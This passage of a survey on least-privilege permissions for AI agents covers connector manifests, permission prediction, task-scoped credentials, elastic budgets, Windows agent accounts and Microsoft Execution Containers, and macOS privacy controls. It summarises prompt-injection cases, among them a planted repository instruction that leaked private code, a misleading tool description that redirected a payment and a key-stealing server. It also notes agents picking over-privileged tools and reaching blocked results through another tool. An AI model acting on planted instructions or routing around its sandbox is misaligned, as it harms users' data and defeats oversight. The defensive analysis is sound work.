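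*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through an MCP server. The user signs in with a classic access token, which covers every repository (a project's store of code) that the user can reach. The agent then has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools for that repository.

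Suppose the user has 50 repositories, and count each tool on each repository as one right. H then has up to 40 × 50 = 2,000 members and N has 2, so the excess is up to 1,998. The count is rough because some tools may not act on a repository, but it suggests that most of the excess comes from the token covering every repository. Removing all 16 writing tools would still leave 1,200 rights, while limiting the token to one repository would leave 40.

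Attackers can exploit excess permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. They say the attack would have been prevented by a fine-grained token, which GitHub already offered and which can be limited to reading one chosen repository. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. The missing standard didn't make a broad token necessary, but it helps explain why people choose one, because the agent has no ordinary way to request a different token when the task changes.

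*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial company's system for checking customers' identities. The system's tools started with broad rights because the company's access system could not tie a credential to one agent's task.

Narrowing the rights an agent holds (H) requires estimating the rights its task needs (N). The four approaches below base that estimate on a developer's declaration, the user's past decisions, the text of the task, or the agent's own choices as it works. Only the tests of declared permissions involved files and programs on a computer; the others concerned online accounts, company services, or personal data that an agent passes to online tools.

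### Permissions that a connector declares

Li, Li and colleagues had left open the problem of how to limit MCP servers. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapted Android's permission system. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files, running commands or connecting to the network. The researchers derived the 18 available kinds from Android's permissions and the privacy controls in macOS.

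The user fills in the details when the server runs. Suppose an agent writes documentation for a program, using one server for files and another for web pages. The file server's manifest lists reading and writing, and the user makes the code folder readable and a single README file writable. The web server's manifest lists network access, and the user supplies the address of the site it may contact. AgentBound then runs each server in a Docker container with access to nothing else. If the agent requests a kind of access not listed in the manifest, AgentBound stops the run. The manifest limits H to what the developer thinks the server might need, and the user's choices bring it closer to N.

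Thousands of existing servers have no manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had language models read the code of 296 popular servers and write a manifest for each. According to these manifests, 74% of the servers need to read files and 49% need to write them. The 74% is about three times the share of servers in which Li and colleagues' broader scan found file calls, though that scan skipped third-party libraries. The models also listed some access that servers do not need. One developer replied that their server only contacted web services and never read local files.

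Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of the manifests are correct, but this figure rests on about 21 replies. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and roughly three quarters did not respond. Developers accepted 17 manifests, rejected 4 and were still discussing another 4. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and found that 96.5% of the individual entries matched. That percentage is inflated because most entries record kinds of access that a server obviously doesn't use. At least one entry differed for 20 of the 48 servers. Most of the differences were omissions, which would probably break part of the server because AgentBound blocks anything the manifest doesn't list.

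For the security tests, the researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves. A server they built to steal an SSH key succeeded without AgentBound. When they blocked only its network access, the server could read the key but not send it. When they also restricted its file access, it couldn't read the key. They then tried four servers from a public collection of attacks. AgentBound stopped the two that contacted an unapproved address. It did not stop an attack through a database that the server was allowed to use, or a misleading tool description that made the model redirect a cryptocurrency payment. Of ten vulnerable servers from a security challenge, it stopped the attacks on six, failed on three, and had mixed results on one that combined several attacks.

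AgentBound added less than half a second to a server's start and under a millisecond to each operation. Writing a manifest by hand took about 20 minutes. This supports the explanation that third-party MCP servers run with full rights because a standard is missing, since developers can declare limits with little work once they have a common vocabulary and an app that enforces it. But a small group of researchers built both the vocabulary and the enforcement, so the maker of a large agent app could have done the same for its own users.

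AgentBound's current version controls access to files, environment variables and the network. Finer control of the clipboard, camera and location would require a trusted helper app on each operating system.

### Predicting what the user would allow

If an agent handles a lot of personal data, asking the user about each item soon becomes tiresome. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to predict the user's answers. They recruited 205 people in the United States, who imagined they were training a personal assistant. For each request, participants decided whether the assistant could share a piece of data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service, and whether their decision applied permanently or only once.

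The predictor has two parts. One compares the user with people who have made similar decisions, much as a film recommender does. The other is a language model that reads the user's earlier decisions, along with their age, education and attitudes to privacy. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

Participants granted 69% of the requests in the test, so granting every request would have been right 69% of the time. For a new user with no history, the predictor did slightly worse, at 66.9%. With a history of one to four queries, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. Even with the full history, it granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused. When it acted only if it was confident, its accuracy reached 94.4%, but the user had to answer the other 74% of requests.

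Wu and colleagues tested the predictor only on answers that participants had made permanent. On average, participants gave one-time answers to more than half of the requests, and these are probably harder to predict, since people may choose them when the answer depends on the situation. Participants also disagreed most about sensitive items, including account credentials, driving licences and passports, so the predictor is likely to be least accurate on these, where mistakes would do the most damage.

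People allow more than a task needs, so even a perfect predictor of their choices would too. Participants agreed to share unnecessary data 78% of the time when they mistook it for necessary data, and 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. A predictor trained on these answers would spare the user some prompts but still allow much of the unnecessary sharing.

The study also includes little about local files. A participant can refuse to share a passport number with a travel tool, but an operating system manages files and folders without identifying whether any of them contain that number.

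### Choosing credentials from the text of the task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes a system in which a small language model reads the task description before the agent starts. The model predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The system gives the agent a credential only if the model predicts a need for it and the role of the user's department allows it. It also removes one permission from certain risky pairs. Text that the agent reads later cannot make it misuse the credentials that the system withheld.

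Noyan tested this on invented tasks for a fictional company with six departments, using 500 tasks to train the model and 100 to test it. Each permission has a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk, and the 15 weights add up to 31. Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, the department roles alone reduced the total weight by 27.9%, and adding the model increased the reduction to 84.4%.

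This measure makes the system look better than it is, because it also counts the removal of permissions that the task needs. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The separate figures for excess and shortfall are more useful. At the setting Noyan recommends, the model left an average of only 0.53 excess permissions out of 31, but 21% of the tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed at its main setting, but its average excess was about twice as large.

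Noyan had set two conditions for practical use in advance. No more than 10% of tasks could fall short, and at least 90% of the permissions granted had to be necessary, averaged across the 15 types. None of the versions met both. Because there were only 100 test tasks, the true share of tasks that fall short at the recommended setting could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

A better model might not help much, because some of the permissions are too broad. Permission to read a database covers both harmless and confidential records, and it accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. IronClaw's four tool permissions are also too broad.

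Noyan argues that companies assigned access by role because no one could reissue an employee's access for every task, whereas software can read an agent's task as soon as it arrives. This is a good argument for a company that issues credentials centrally. On a personal computer, however, an agent running as the user can open credentials in the home folder that nobody issued to it, so the method would also need a sandbox to hide them.

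PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), also bases permissions on the task but aims to be more precise. It authorizes only the operations one task involves, whereas OAuth, the usual way for one online service to gain access to a user's account at another, generally grants access by kind of operation. *Beyond OAuth* treats the agent as untrustworthy and compares it to an escrow company, which holds money but can release it only on agreed terms.

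Enforcing a narrow grant seems easier than working out what it should contain, at least for online services. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), each credential lists the permitted actions and the data they apply to, and the service checks both before it acts. In the version where a stolen credential is useless without a private key, the service handled all eight test cases correctly. However, the researchers wrote the permissions for each task by hand, so they did not have to estimate N.

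### Showing the agent what its rights cost

Agents often have several tools that could do the same job with different rights. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more rights than necessary over 30% of the time. AgenTRIM, a research system, addresses this by limiting which tools the agent can see at each step. The alternative is to show the agent how powerful each tool is and let it choose. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tests this with labels such as "administer, 8/10" on tools that all work. It also compares the labels with simply telling the agent to prefer fewer rights.

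An agent can ignore a label, so Parkinson and colleagues combine such information with limits that the agent cannot change. Under their proposal, called elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a few basic rights and can borrow others within bounds set by its owner. Each borrowed right expires; in their example, rights to read last at most 60 minutes and rights to write at most 20. Borrowed rights draw on a budget for every minute they are held, so the agent can save budget by returning them early. A separate program, the issuer, tracks the budget and withdraws all borrowed rights if the budget runs out.

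The cost per minute is s × Σ(h × w), where the sum covers all borrowed rights:

- w is the power of a right: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
- h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made other requests recently.
- s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something.

If the session has involved k of those three elements, s is 1/(1 − k/3), which gives 1.5 for one element and 3 for two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. Returning a right doesn't lower k, because the model may still have the data in its context.

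In one example, the agent can already read public issues, which count as untrusted text, and the user asks it to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a way to send data out, so s rises to 3, and the two rights together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 with the surcharge for a recent request. If the agent holds read access for six minutes, then both rights for another six, and then returns them, it uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

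In another example, an issue contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary read access to eight private repositories, one a minute, before a ninth would exceed its budget. When it asks to publish, the issuer refuses because the request would complete the forbidden combination. The issuer refuses again when the agent asks after losing its read access. The ban on the combination prevents the theft, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read.

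The budget also sets a mathematical limit on an agent's total access over any period. This total is calculated by multiplying each borrowed right's weight, based on its power, by the minutes the agent holds it, then adding the results. It cannot exceed the starting budget plus whatever the agent receives during the period, apart from a small overrun if withdrawing rights takes time. With a full budget of 600 units, a refill of 5 a minute and no extra allowance from the owner, the limit for an hour is 900, enough to read 15 repositories for the whole hour. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this limits exposure but not harm, since an agent can leak a file in seconds.

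The paper illustrates the proposal with a short simulation that uses made-up numbers, and includes no test with a real agent. It suggests comparing agents that see no costs, agents instructed to prefer fewer rights, agents that see costs, and agents that see costs and have an enforced budget. Developers could easily add costs to existing tools if showing them were enough, but they would still need an issuer if only the budget worked.

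An issuer can limit only the rights that pass through it, so the system assumes that the agent has no other source of access. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption. A local agent with the user's full rights would violate it, because the agent could use a GitHub login already on the computer. Developers could build part of the system now for online access. GitHub can issue app tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions, although withdrawing a token sooner would require an online check or a proxy.

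### Estimates that turn out wrong

An agent may not know what it needs until it has started. While fixing a build, it might find that the fault is in another repository. Noyan's system has to estimate what the agent needs before the agent has looked at anything, while AgentBound, the predictor and elastic least privilege can make at least some decisions later. Deciding later gives a better idea of those needs, but by then planted text may have shaped the agent's request.

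Even an early estimate is reliable only if the task description is. Noyan acknowledges that the model will grant too much if someone has tampered with the description, and the test included only legitimate tasks. A model reading the prompt from Anthropic's phishing exercise might well have decided that the task needed the cloud key.

One reply is to set limits that no request can exceed, such as those of the department's role or those set by the agent's owner. These limits contain the damage, but they have to be broader than N because they cover many tasks. Parkinson and colleagues also suggest that when the owner has to decide, the explanation should come from the issuer's records of the task and the rights involved. This is better than relying on the agent's own account, as many approval prompts do.

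Critics also object that ordinary language is too ambiguous to yield a precise set of rights. *Beyond OAuth* replies that PAuth addresses the problem of authorization. This is reasonable within limits, because the system can enforce a precise grant whoever interprets the request. But if the request is misinterpreted, the system will enforce the wrong grant.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested strict grants with live models and found that they can block harmless variations in how an agent carries out a task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that narrow permissions can complicate work that involves several steps. Noyan argues that the system should still lean towards refusing high-risk permissions, because a missing permission gives an attacker nothing. That makes sense for a single task, but people who keep running into refusals may permanently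 grant broad rights to get on with their work.

Elastic least privilege includes a partial remedy. The owner receives proposals to make a right permanent if an agent has borrowed it in many recent tasks, and to remove permanent rights the agent no longer uses. The owner still has to read these proposals, and a series of sensible additions could recreate the broad access the system is meant to avoid.

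### Harmless permissions that combine

Even when a task needs every right the agent holds, the combination can be dangerous. A coding agent that can read keys and reach any website, for example, could leak those keys. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* points out that permissions for individual actions cannot stop an agent from sending sensitive content to an approved destination.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) applies this objection to groups of agents. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads or communicate with it directly. To find the connections that matter most, Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree of divisions and teams. The distance between two rights is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both (the whole company is at depth 0) and F is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2.

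For example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. The distance between a sensitive right in each is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two rights in the same Finance team, at depth 3, are only about 0.014 apart. If two agents are connected and the widest distance between their relevant rights reaches a threshold the company has chosen, Parisel draws an arrow from one to the other. The method then looks for paths of arrows that could influence an approval or connect parts of the company that should stay separate.

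In one of his examples, an agent writes the evidence for a review. A second agent reads it and makes a decision that can give the first agent access to another resource. The first agent can influence that decision through the evidence it writes, but a check of its permissions alone would find nothing wrong because it cannot approve its own access.

Parisel constructed this example and has not tested the method on a real company. An arrow shows only that one agent could influence another, and the method will probably raise many false alarms. He presents the method as an addition to least privilege. On a personal computer, any two agents with the user's full rights can influence each other, because each can write files that the other reads. Least privilege would remove many of those connections by limiting each agent to the folders it needs.

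Rules that ban risky pairs of permissions can block legitimate work. In Noyan's tests, these rules had no effect when the model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the model, they reduced the risk weight of three departments' roles by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions. Noyan suggests applying the rules only when the agent tries to use the second permission of a pair, which should avoid nearly all of these refusals, but has not tested this.

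Elastic least privilege tracks what the agent has handled, but it still blocks some ordinary work. After reading untrusted text and private code, an agent can't publish anything in that session, even if the user wants to move the code to a public repository. The owner then has to approve an exception, or a trusted process has to clean the material and pass it to a new session. A local agent that regularly works with both web pages and private files would often run into this rule. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that the two main remaining gaps are limits on combined authority and enforcement while the agent is running.

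## November 2025 to October 2026: Windows gives agents their own accounts and containers

Restricting an agent's rights does little good if the agent can reach the same files another way. On a personal computer, the operating system is best placed to prevent this. In November 2025, Microsoft began testing a design that runs an agent under its own Windows account. In June 2026, it added Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let an agent's maker list the files and network connections the agent may use. MXC became generally available on 7 October.

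### A separate account

Microsoft first tried the agent account with Copilot Actions, an assistant that carries out tasks by clicking and typing in apps. It offered this to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a setting that creates an agent account and an agent workspace. The account is a separate operating-system account for the agent. The workspace is a second Windows session with its own desktop, where the agent can work while the user does something else. Microsoft says the workspace is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine.

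Copilot Actions and the apps it operates run under the agent account rather than the user's, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). Windows can therefore deny them access to files that the user can open, and it can record whether the user or the agent made a change.

The setting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Once on, it applies to everyone who uses the computer. In November 2025, Microsoft advised people to enable it only "if you understand the security implications", according to Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security*.

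Microsoft also promised to defend the workspace as a security boundary, under the criteria it uses to decide which flaws need a security fix. If planted text leads an agent to open a file outside its workspace's limits, Microsoft is committed to fixing the flaw. That is a stronger commitment than Anthropic made for its desktop extensions or OpenClaw's developers made for their default installation.

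### Six folders at once

The agent account has limited access to the user's profile, the folder that holds most of a person's files and settings. At first, turning on the setting let agents read and write in six folders in the profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Users could withdraw that access only by turning the whole feature off. If a user moved one of the folders to another drive, Windows applied the permission to the new location too.

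In December 2025 Microsoft began letting users choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access, be asked every time (the default), or never allow it. Windows itself shows the prompt, and the agent works on a different desktop, so it should be much harder for the agent to answer for the user than if the prompt appeared in the agent's own software.

But the choice covers all six folders as a set. If someone asks an agent to sort their holiday photos, it needs the Pictures folder, but granting access also lets it read and change any tax returns in Documents and anything in Downloads. None of the three options offers read-only access, so an agent that only has to find a photo can also overwrite it.

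This is still far less access than a program normally gets from the user's account. A developer's login keys and a browser's saved cookies are usually in other parts of the profile, which the agent account can't access by default. A browser that the agent opens in its workspace should therefore start without the user's logins. But if the user keeps passwords in a text file on the desktop, the agent can read them once the user approves access.

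The agent account needs no consent to open any folder that every signed-in user can open, such as the computer's public folders, or to run any app installed for all users. An administrator can limit app access by installing an app only for particular people or agents.

The preview fell short of Microsoft's own principles, under which an agent's privileges should be granular, specific and limited in time. Read and write access to six folders is not very granular, and "Allow Always" lasts until the user changes it. Microsoft did say it would add finer controls before general release and introduce stricter rules for agent accounts in stages.

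### Connectors in the registry

Developers can list an MCP server, or connector, in the Windows On-Device Registry, where agents can find it. Starting with the December update, Windows also ran these connectors inside the agent workspace by default and asked the user before letting an agent use them. Each agent has a settings page where the user can turn its connectors on or off.

The registry, unlike an app's configuration file, lets Windows start a connector outside the user's own session and check whether a given agent may use it.

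The gain depends on developers using the registry, because an app that keeps launching servers from its own configuration file bypasses it. Users can choose which connectors an agent may use, but file access is set for the whole agent, so they can't let a notes connector open a folder while keeping a weather connector out of it.

### How a developer writes an MXC policy

MXC is for developers who want to set their own limits. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), which introduced the preview on 2 June, describes one policy format that works with several kinds of isolation. The developer specifies what the program may use, and MXC turns that into Windows settings. MXC also runs on Linux and macOS, using their existing sandboxes.

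The public repository includes a short example, in which a program starts Python to print a greeting. The main part of its policy is:

```
filesystem: {
  readonlyPaths: tools.readonlyPaths,
  readwritePaths: temp.readwritePaths,
},
network: { allowOutbound: false },
timeoutMs: 30_000
```

The first list names folders the program can read but not change. Here a helper function fills it with the locations of installed tools, such as Python. The second list names folders the program can also write to, here those for temporary files. The program can't open outgoing network connections, and the time limit is 30 seconds.

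Microsoft's announcement of general availability, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives a more realistic example, in which a developer asks a coding agent to update a website. The agent needs to read and write the site's code, and it may need to read the production server's configuration to understand how the site runs. So the code goes in the second list and the configuration in the first. The container should then block any attempt by the agent to change the server, even one meant to finish the task faster.

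This is a stricter starting point than the default sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex, which let commands read nearly the whole computer. Under a policy like this one, an agent can't access the developer's private keys unless the policy lists their folder.

It is hard to know what to list, and most research systems that fit permissions to a task had the same weakness. MXC addresses this by recording what a program does. *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes three modes. Enforcement mode blocks anything outside the policy. Learning mode does the same and writes each refused attempt to a report. Permissive mode allows the operation and records it. The reports work only for process containers on Windows.

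Recording what a tool touches is a better basis for a policy than guessing, but it only shows what one run needed. A coding agent that edits a stylesheet today may have to install a package tomorrow. A recording of an untrustworthy run can't be trusted either. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, dsebastien's personal notes on the project, describes an audit option that writes a policy from such a recording. The option turns the sandbox off while it records, so the project's documentation warns developers never to use it on untrusted code. That warning applies to code a model has just written, because such code is untrusted.

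### From policy to process container

Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, read the source code that Microsoft published in June and traced what happens to a policy. The default on Windows is a process container, which runs the code in the user's own session. With the long-established Windows mechanism, AppContainer, it works in five steps:

1. MXC reads the policy and selects the type of container.
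2. Windows gives the container an identity of its own, which starts with almost no access.
3. MXC adds the rights in the policy to that identity.
4. Windows creates the process but keeps it paused. The process gets a fresh set of environment variables instead of its parent's.
5. MXC attaches limits on things like the clipboard and simulated keystrokes, and then lets the process run.

Because of the fourth step, a program in one of these containers doesn't inherit a GitHub token the developer has set in the terminal.

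How Windows enforces the file lists depends on its version. Recent builds can take the whole policy in a single request and set up everything themselves. Microsoft published documentation for that function in late May, which Holmwood reads as a sign that Microsoft intends to keep this method. On other builds, MXC temporarily changes the permissions on the user's real files. It adds a permission for the container to each listed file or folder and removes it afterwards. If MXC crashes before removing these permissions, it removes them the next time it starts.

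The June preview had serious gaps. In the repository, Microsoft warned that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. On Windows, a developer couldn't allow a project folder while denying one file inside it, so an agent could still read a key left in the project. The repository also listed host filtering as unsupported on Windows, although Microsoft wrote in its June post that process isolation restricts access to network domains outside the policy. Holmwood found firewall code for host lists, so the feature may have been partly finished.

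demondelap1ace (2026), in *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)*, a Chinese-language post by a pseudonymous blogger, adds that MXC silently failed to enforce some of the rules a developer could write. This is worse than a missing feature. A developer who gets an error knows to look for another safeguard, but one who gets no error ships the agent believing that the rule works.

### From policy to session container

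A process container may be too restrictive for agents that need a desktop or many long-running programs. A session container gives the agent its own account, as the agent workspace does. According to Holmwood, Windows creates the new account, MXC shares the folders named in the policy with it, and the command runs under it. When the work is over, MXC ends the session and removes the account.

The new account has no access to the user's profile, personal registry settings or encrypted secrets, so each of the user's folders that the agent needs must be shared explicitly. Holmwood could not tell from the code what else the account can do, because a Windows component that Microsoft had not yet released sets the account's privileges. The account might be able to open anything that an ordinary second user of the computer could.

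When MXC shares a folder, Windows extends the permission to everything inside it, so sharing a whole drive would expose nearly all of the drive. MXC's developers added what they call an emergency filter, which drops requests to share drive roots, the Windows folder and a few other system locations. They write in code comments that the filter misses some ways of naming these folders and that the proper fix belongs in Windows.

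Holmwood's list of blocked locations includes the folder that contains all users' profiles but not the individual profiles inside it, so a careless developer could apparently still share a person's entire home folder. Like the older boundary between user and administrator, the filter mostly protects the system. The safety of the files that matter most to the owner depends on how carefully the developer writes the policy.

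### What was ready in October

The preview in June covered less than Microsoft's plans did, and some of the plans were still unfulfilled at general release.

| Part | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process containers | Preview | Available |
| Session containers | Preview, without an interactive desktop | Available, with a separate desktop |
| Linux containers on Windows | On the roadmap | Available |
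| Small virtual machines | On the roadmap | Experimental |
| Company rules set through Intune | Described as part of the design | Promised "soon" |
| Entra identities that separate agents from users | Described as part of the design | Promised "soon" |

The last two rows matter mainly to companies. Companies use Intune to manage their employees' computers, and Entra is Microsoft's identity service. Millward (2026) also reports in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that the Intune policies were still to come after the October release. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* likewise uses the future tense for Entra, saying it "will help" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

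That page also shows how identity differs from containment. In its example, a coding agent runs in the user's session, and Windows can tag the processes it starts. The tag would help distinguish a script started by the agent from one started by the user, which otherwise look much alike. But it doesn't remove any rights. A tagged process outside a container can still open the same private key, although the company has a better record of whether the agent or the user opened it.

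### Who uses it

GitHub's Copilot CLI was the first adopter Microsoft described in any detail. In June, it used process containers to limit what the code its agent generates can do. According to dsebastien, Copilot's local sandboxing became generally available on the same day as MXC, and GitHub's documentation describes it as a lighter form of isolation than a container or virtual machine.

Microsoft also said in June that OpenClaw runs its gateway and node on Windows with MXC. This would go further than OpenClaw's own sandbox, because a container around the gateway could also limit a malicious plugin inside it. The protection depends on the container's policy, since a container with write access to all of a user's documents would still leave those documents exposed.

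OpenAI's use of MXC is less clear. In June, an OpenAI engineer said that working with Microsoft on MXC let the company explore new patterns, but didn't promise to ship anything. By October, Clubic listed Codex among the products that support MXC, along with OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio and Unsloth AI. A commenter on the forum Hacker News also wrote that Codex uses MXC on Windows, but dsebastien couldn't confirm this from MXC's code or documentation. Codex already had its own Windows sandbox by May, so it has less need of Microsoft's.

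Clubic lists Claude Code, Perplexity and Raycast among the products still to come. Claude Code's absence is notable because it had no sandbox for native Windows in October.

These dates are some of the best evidence for the missing-standard explanation. OpenAI had to build its own Windows sandbox and Anthropic went without one, but once Microsoft offered a common interface, several makers adopted it within about four months. Some probably wanted a sandbox all along but were unwilling to build one. From October 2026, the explanation is weaker for new Windows agents, at least as a reason for having no limits at all.

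MXC's container enforces limits from outside the agent, which is the protection desktop agents have most often lacked. But the developer or administrator sets those limits, and the agent can't extend them when it finds that it needs another folder. dsebastien reports that a Hacker News commenter asked for a sandbox that starts with very little access and lets the user grant blocked requests later, without holding up the agent. The agent workspace does let an agent ask for access during a task, but each request covers six folders at once.

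### Agents that don't use it

As Clubic points out, MXC doesn't apply automatically to agents on Windows 11, and it protects only the work that an app runs inside it. If an agent's developer doesn't use MXC, the agent installs as before and runs with all the user's rights. Android, by contrast, isolates every app whether or not its developer wants it to.

An agent may use MXC for only a small part of its work. According to Microsoft's announcement, developers can contain the model's output, plugins, tools, the software around the model, or the entire agent. A developer could truthfully claim MXC support for an agent that runs its shell commands in a container but its built-in file tools outside it. Claude Code's own sandbox has that gap, and in the *Ring-0 by Default* experiments, an agent blocked from doing something with one tool often got the same result with another. A buyer would need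 to know which parts of the agent run inside the container.

In one of Microsoft's demonstrations, Replit builds a file-cleanup app on Windows using a folder that the user selects. This is a good model for giving an agent narrow access. People already select folders every day, and the selection identifies exactly which files the task involves. If the container then opens only that folder, the user has granted a narrow right without reading a permission prompt.

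Companies will have some ways to deal with agents that don't use MXC. Microsoft said in its June post that companies could use Intune to require isolation, but the policies Millward describes are for agents that have already integrated MXC. To deal with other agents, a company first has to know they exist. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* reports that Microsoft's security products are expanding to recognize 60 types of local agent. These products could alert an administrator to an uncontained agent, but people using their own laptops at home usually have no administrator.

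### What outsiders have found

Little evidence comes from outside Microsoft. Holmwood's account is the most detailed, but he says it describes how the isolation works, not whether it is effective. He also read the June code, which Microsoft changed before the stable release.

dsebastien looked at the October version. The documentation now says that Windows process containers enforce denied files, which closes one of the gaps in the preview. Microsoft removed the warning about security boundaries from the repository on 6 October, the day before the release. No isolation mechanism changed with it, according to dsebastien, who still regards MXC as a guardrail against accidents and not a barrier against a determined attacker.

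That caution is sensible, though removing a warning at release is ordinary practice and doesn't show that the June problems remain. The Hacker News discussion is inconclusive. One commenter had almost no confidence in the code and thought the documentation read as if a language model had written it. Another claimed to have escaped the sandbox but offered no evidence when asked. Others argued that setting up three operating systems' sandboxes correctly is hard, and that most developers would do worse on their own.

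A fair test would resemble the one by Pirch and colleagues. It would plant a secret in the home folder, give an agent an instruction to steal it, and compare the same agent with and without MXC. The test should use the policies that real products ship, because a strong container with a loose policy would fail to protect the secret, just as having no sandbox would.

### Dynamic Permissions

On 19 October Microsoft announced a further control for companies, which would give an agent only the rights that an approved task needs, for as long as the task lasts. Help Net Security calls it Dynamic Permissions, and The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* calls it Dynamic Agent Permissions. Company-wide rules set an upper limit on an agent's rights, the agent can never gain a right that its user lacks, and some actions can require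 a person's approval.

The scheme relies on Entra Agent ID, which gives an agent an identity separate from its user's. Microsoft is extending this to local agents, including ones that its security software discovers automatically. The separate identity lets a company block a misbehaving agent while the employee keeps working, which would not be possible if the agent used the employee's account.

The system can also reduce an agent's rights during a task. In Help Net Security's example, an expense-processing agent reads suspicious instructions and then tries to do something unrelated. The system could revoke its permission to approve expenses but let it keep reviewing them. If the risk rose further, the system could isolate or stop the agent.

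As described, this is the closest of Microsoft's designs to a permission bridge, because the grants are specific, temporary and enforced outside the agent. It also resembles elastic least privilege and shares the difficulty of working out what a task needs. Help Net Security reports no figures on how often Microsoft's system gets this wrong. Reacting to risk may also fail to stop a leak, which may be over before any warning sign appears.

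Microsoft also plans to have AI systems called Guardian Agents watch the other agents and recommend or apply restrictions. Like OpenClaw's reviewer, they can make mistakes or be misled by planted text. They are much safer if they can only tighten an agent's rights within fixed rules, because an error would then interrupt some work instead of leaking a file.

These are mostly announcements so far. Windows Central reported about two weeks after the MXC release that Project Perception, the security system that includes the Guardian Agents, was still not widely available. On a local computer, the company would also have to run the agent in a container or give it a separate account, because revoking the rights the company issued to the agent does not revoke a login saved in the user's home folder.

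## October to December 2026: macOS narrows Full Disk Access

Even when an app runs as the user, macOS requires separate permission to read some private data. Full Disk Access is a single permission that covers nearly all of this data. In 2026 OpenAI and Meta both released features that needed it to read a person's text messages. Apple objected in October, and in November it began testing a version of macOS that lets users grant access to chosen folders and apps instead.

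### How an app reaches private data

macOS first checks ordinary file permissions, then applies Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which can only restrict access further. TCC covers the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, cloud storage, removable and network drives, and Time Machine backups, according to The Eclectic Light Company's explainer *Permissions, privacy and TCC*. macOS also blocks apps from accessing the data of some other apps, including Messages.

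An app can get access in three ways:

| Route | What the user does | What the app can then read |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a file | Picks it in an Open dialog, drags it to the app or double-clicks it | That file |
| Files & Folders | Answers a macOS prompt when the app tries to read a protected folder | That folder |
| Full Disk Access | Turns it on for the app in System Settings | All the protected folders, and data such as mail, messages and browsing history |

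When an app tries to list a protected folder, TCC identifies the app responsible for the request and checks whether it has Full Disk Access, according to log extracts in The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026). If it doesn't, and the user hasn't yet made a decision about that folder, macOS prompts the user to allow or deny access. Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* explains how to change that decision later in System Settings.

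macOS doesn't ask for permission when a user chooses a file in the Open dialog, because the choice shows what the user wants. A separate system process displays the dialog, so the app gets the chosen file without seeing the rest of the folder. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, in which the user gives the program the right to use one file. Choosing files this way suits an agent that edits a document while the user is present, but not one that has to search a thousand files overnight.

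These controls restrict what apps can read more than what they can write. The Eclectic Light Company, in an earlier *Privacy* article, tested macOS 26.4 and found that TCC checked only reading, so an app could save files to a protected folder without consent. However, Full Disk Access can't override ordinary file permissions, so it doesn't give an app administrator rights.

macOS 27 extended the protection. The Mac developer Michael Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, quotes a finding that it now guards the data folders of some hand-picked apps that don't run in a sandbox. Firefox's profile, for example, became unreadable from Terminal, the Mac's command-line app. Apple also moved the database of the user's privacy choices so that a program with Full Disk Access can no longer edit it.

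### Access inherited from the terminal

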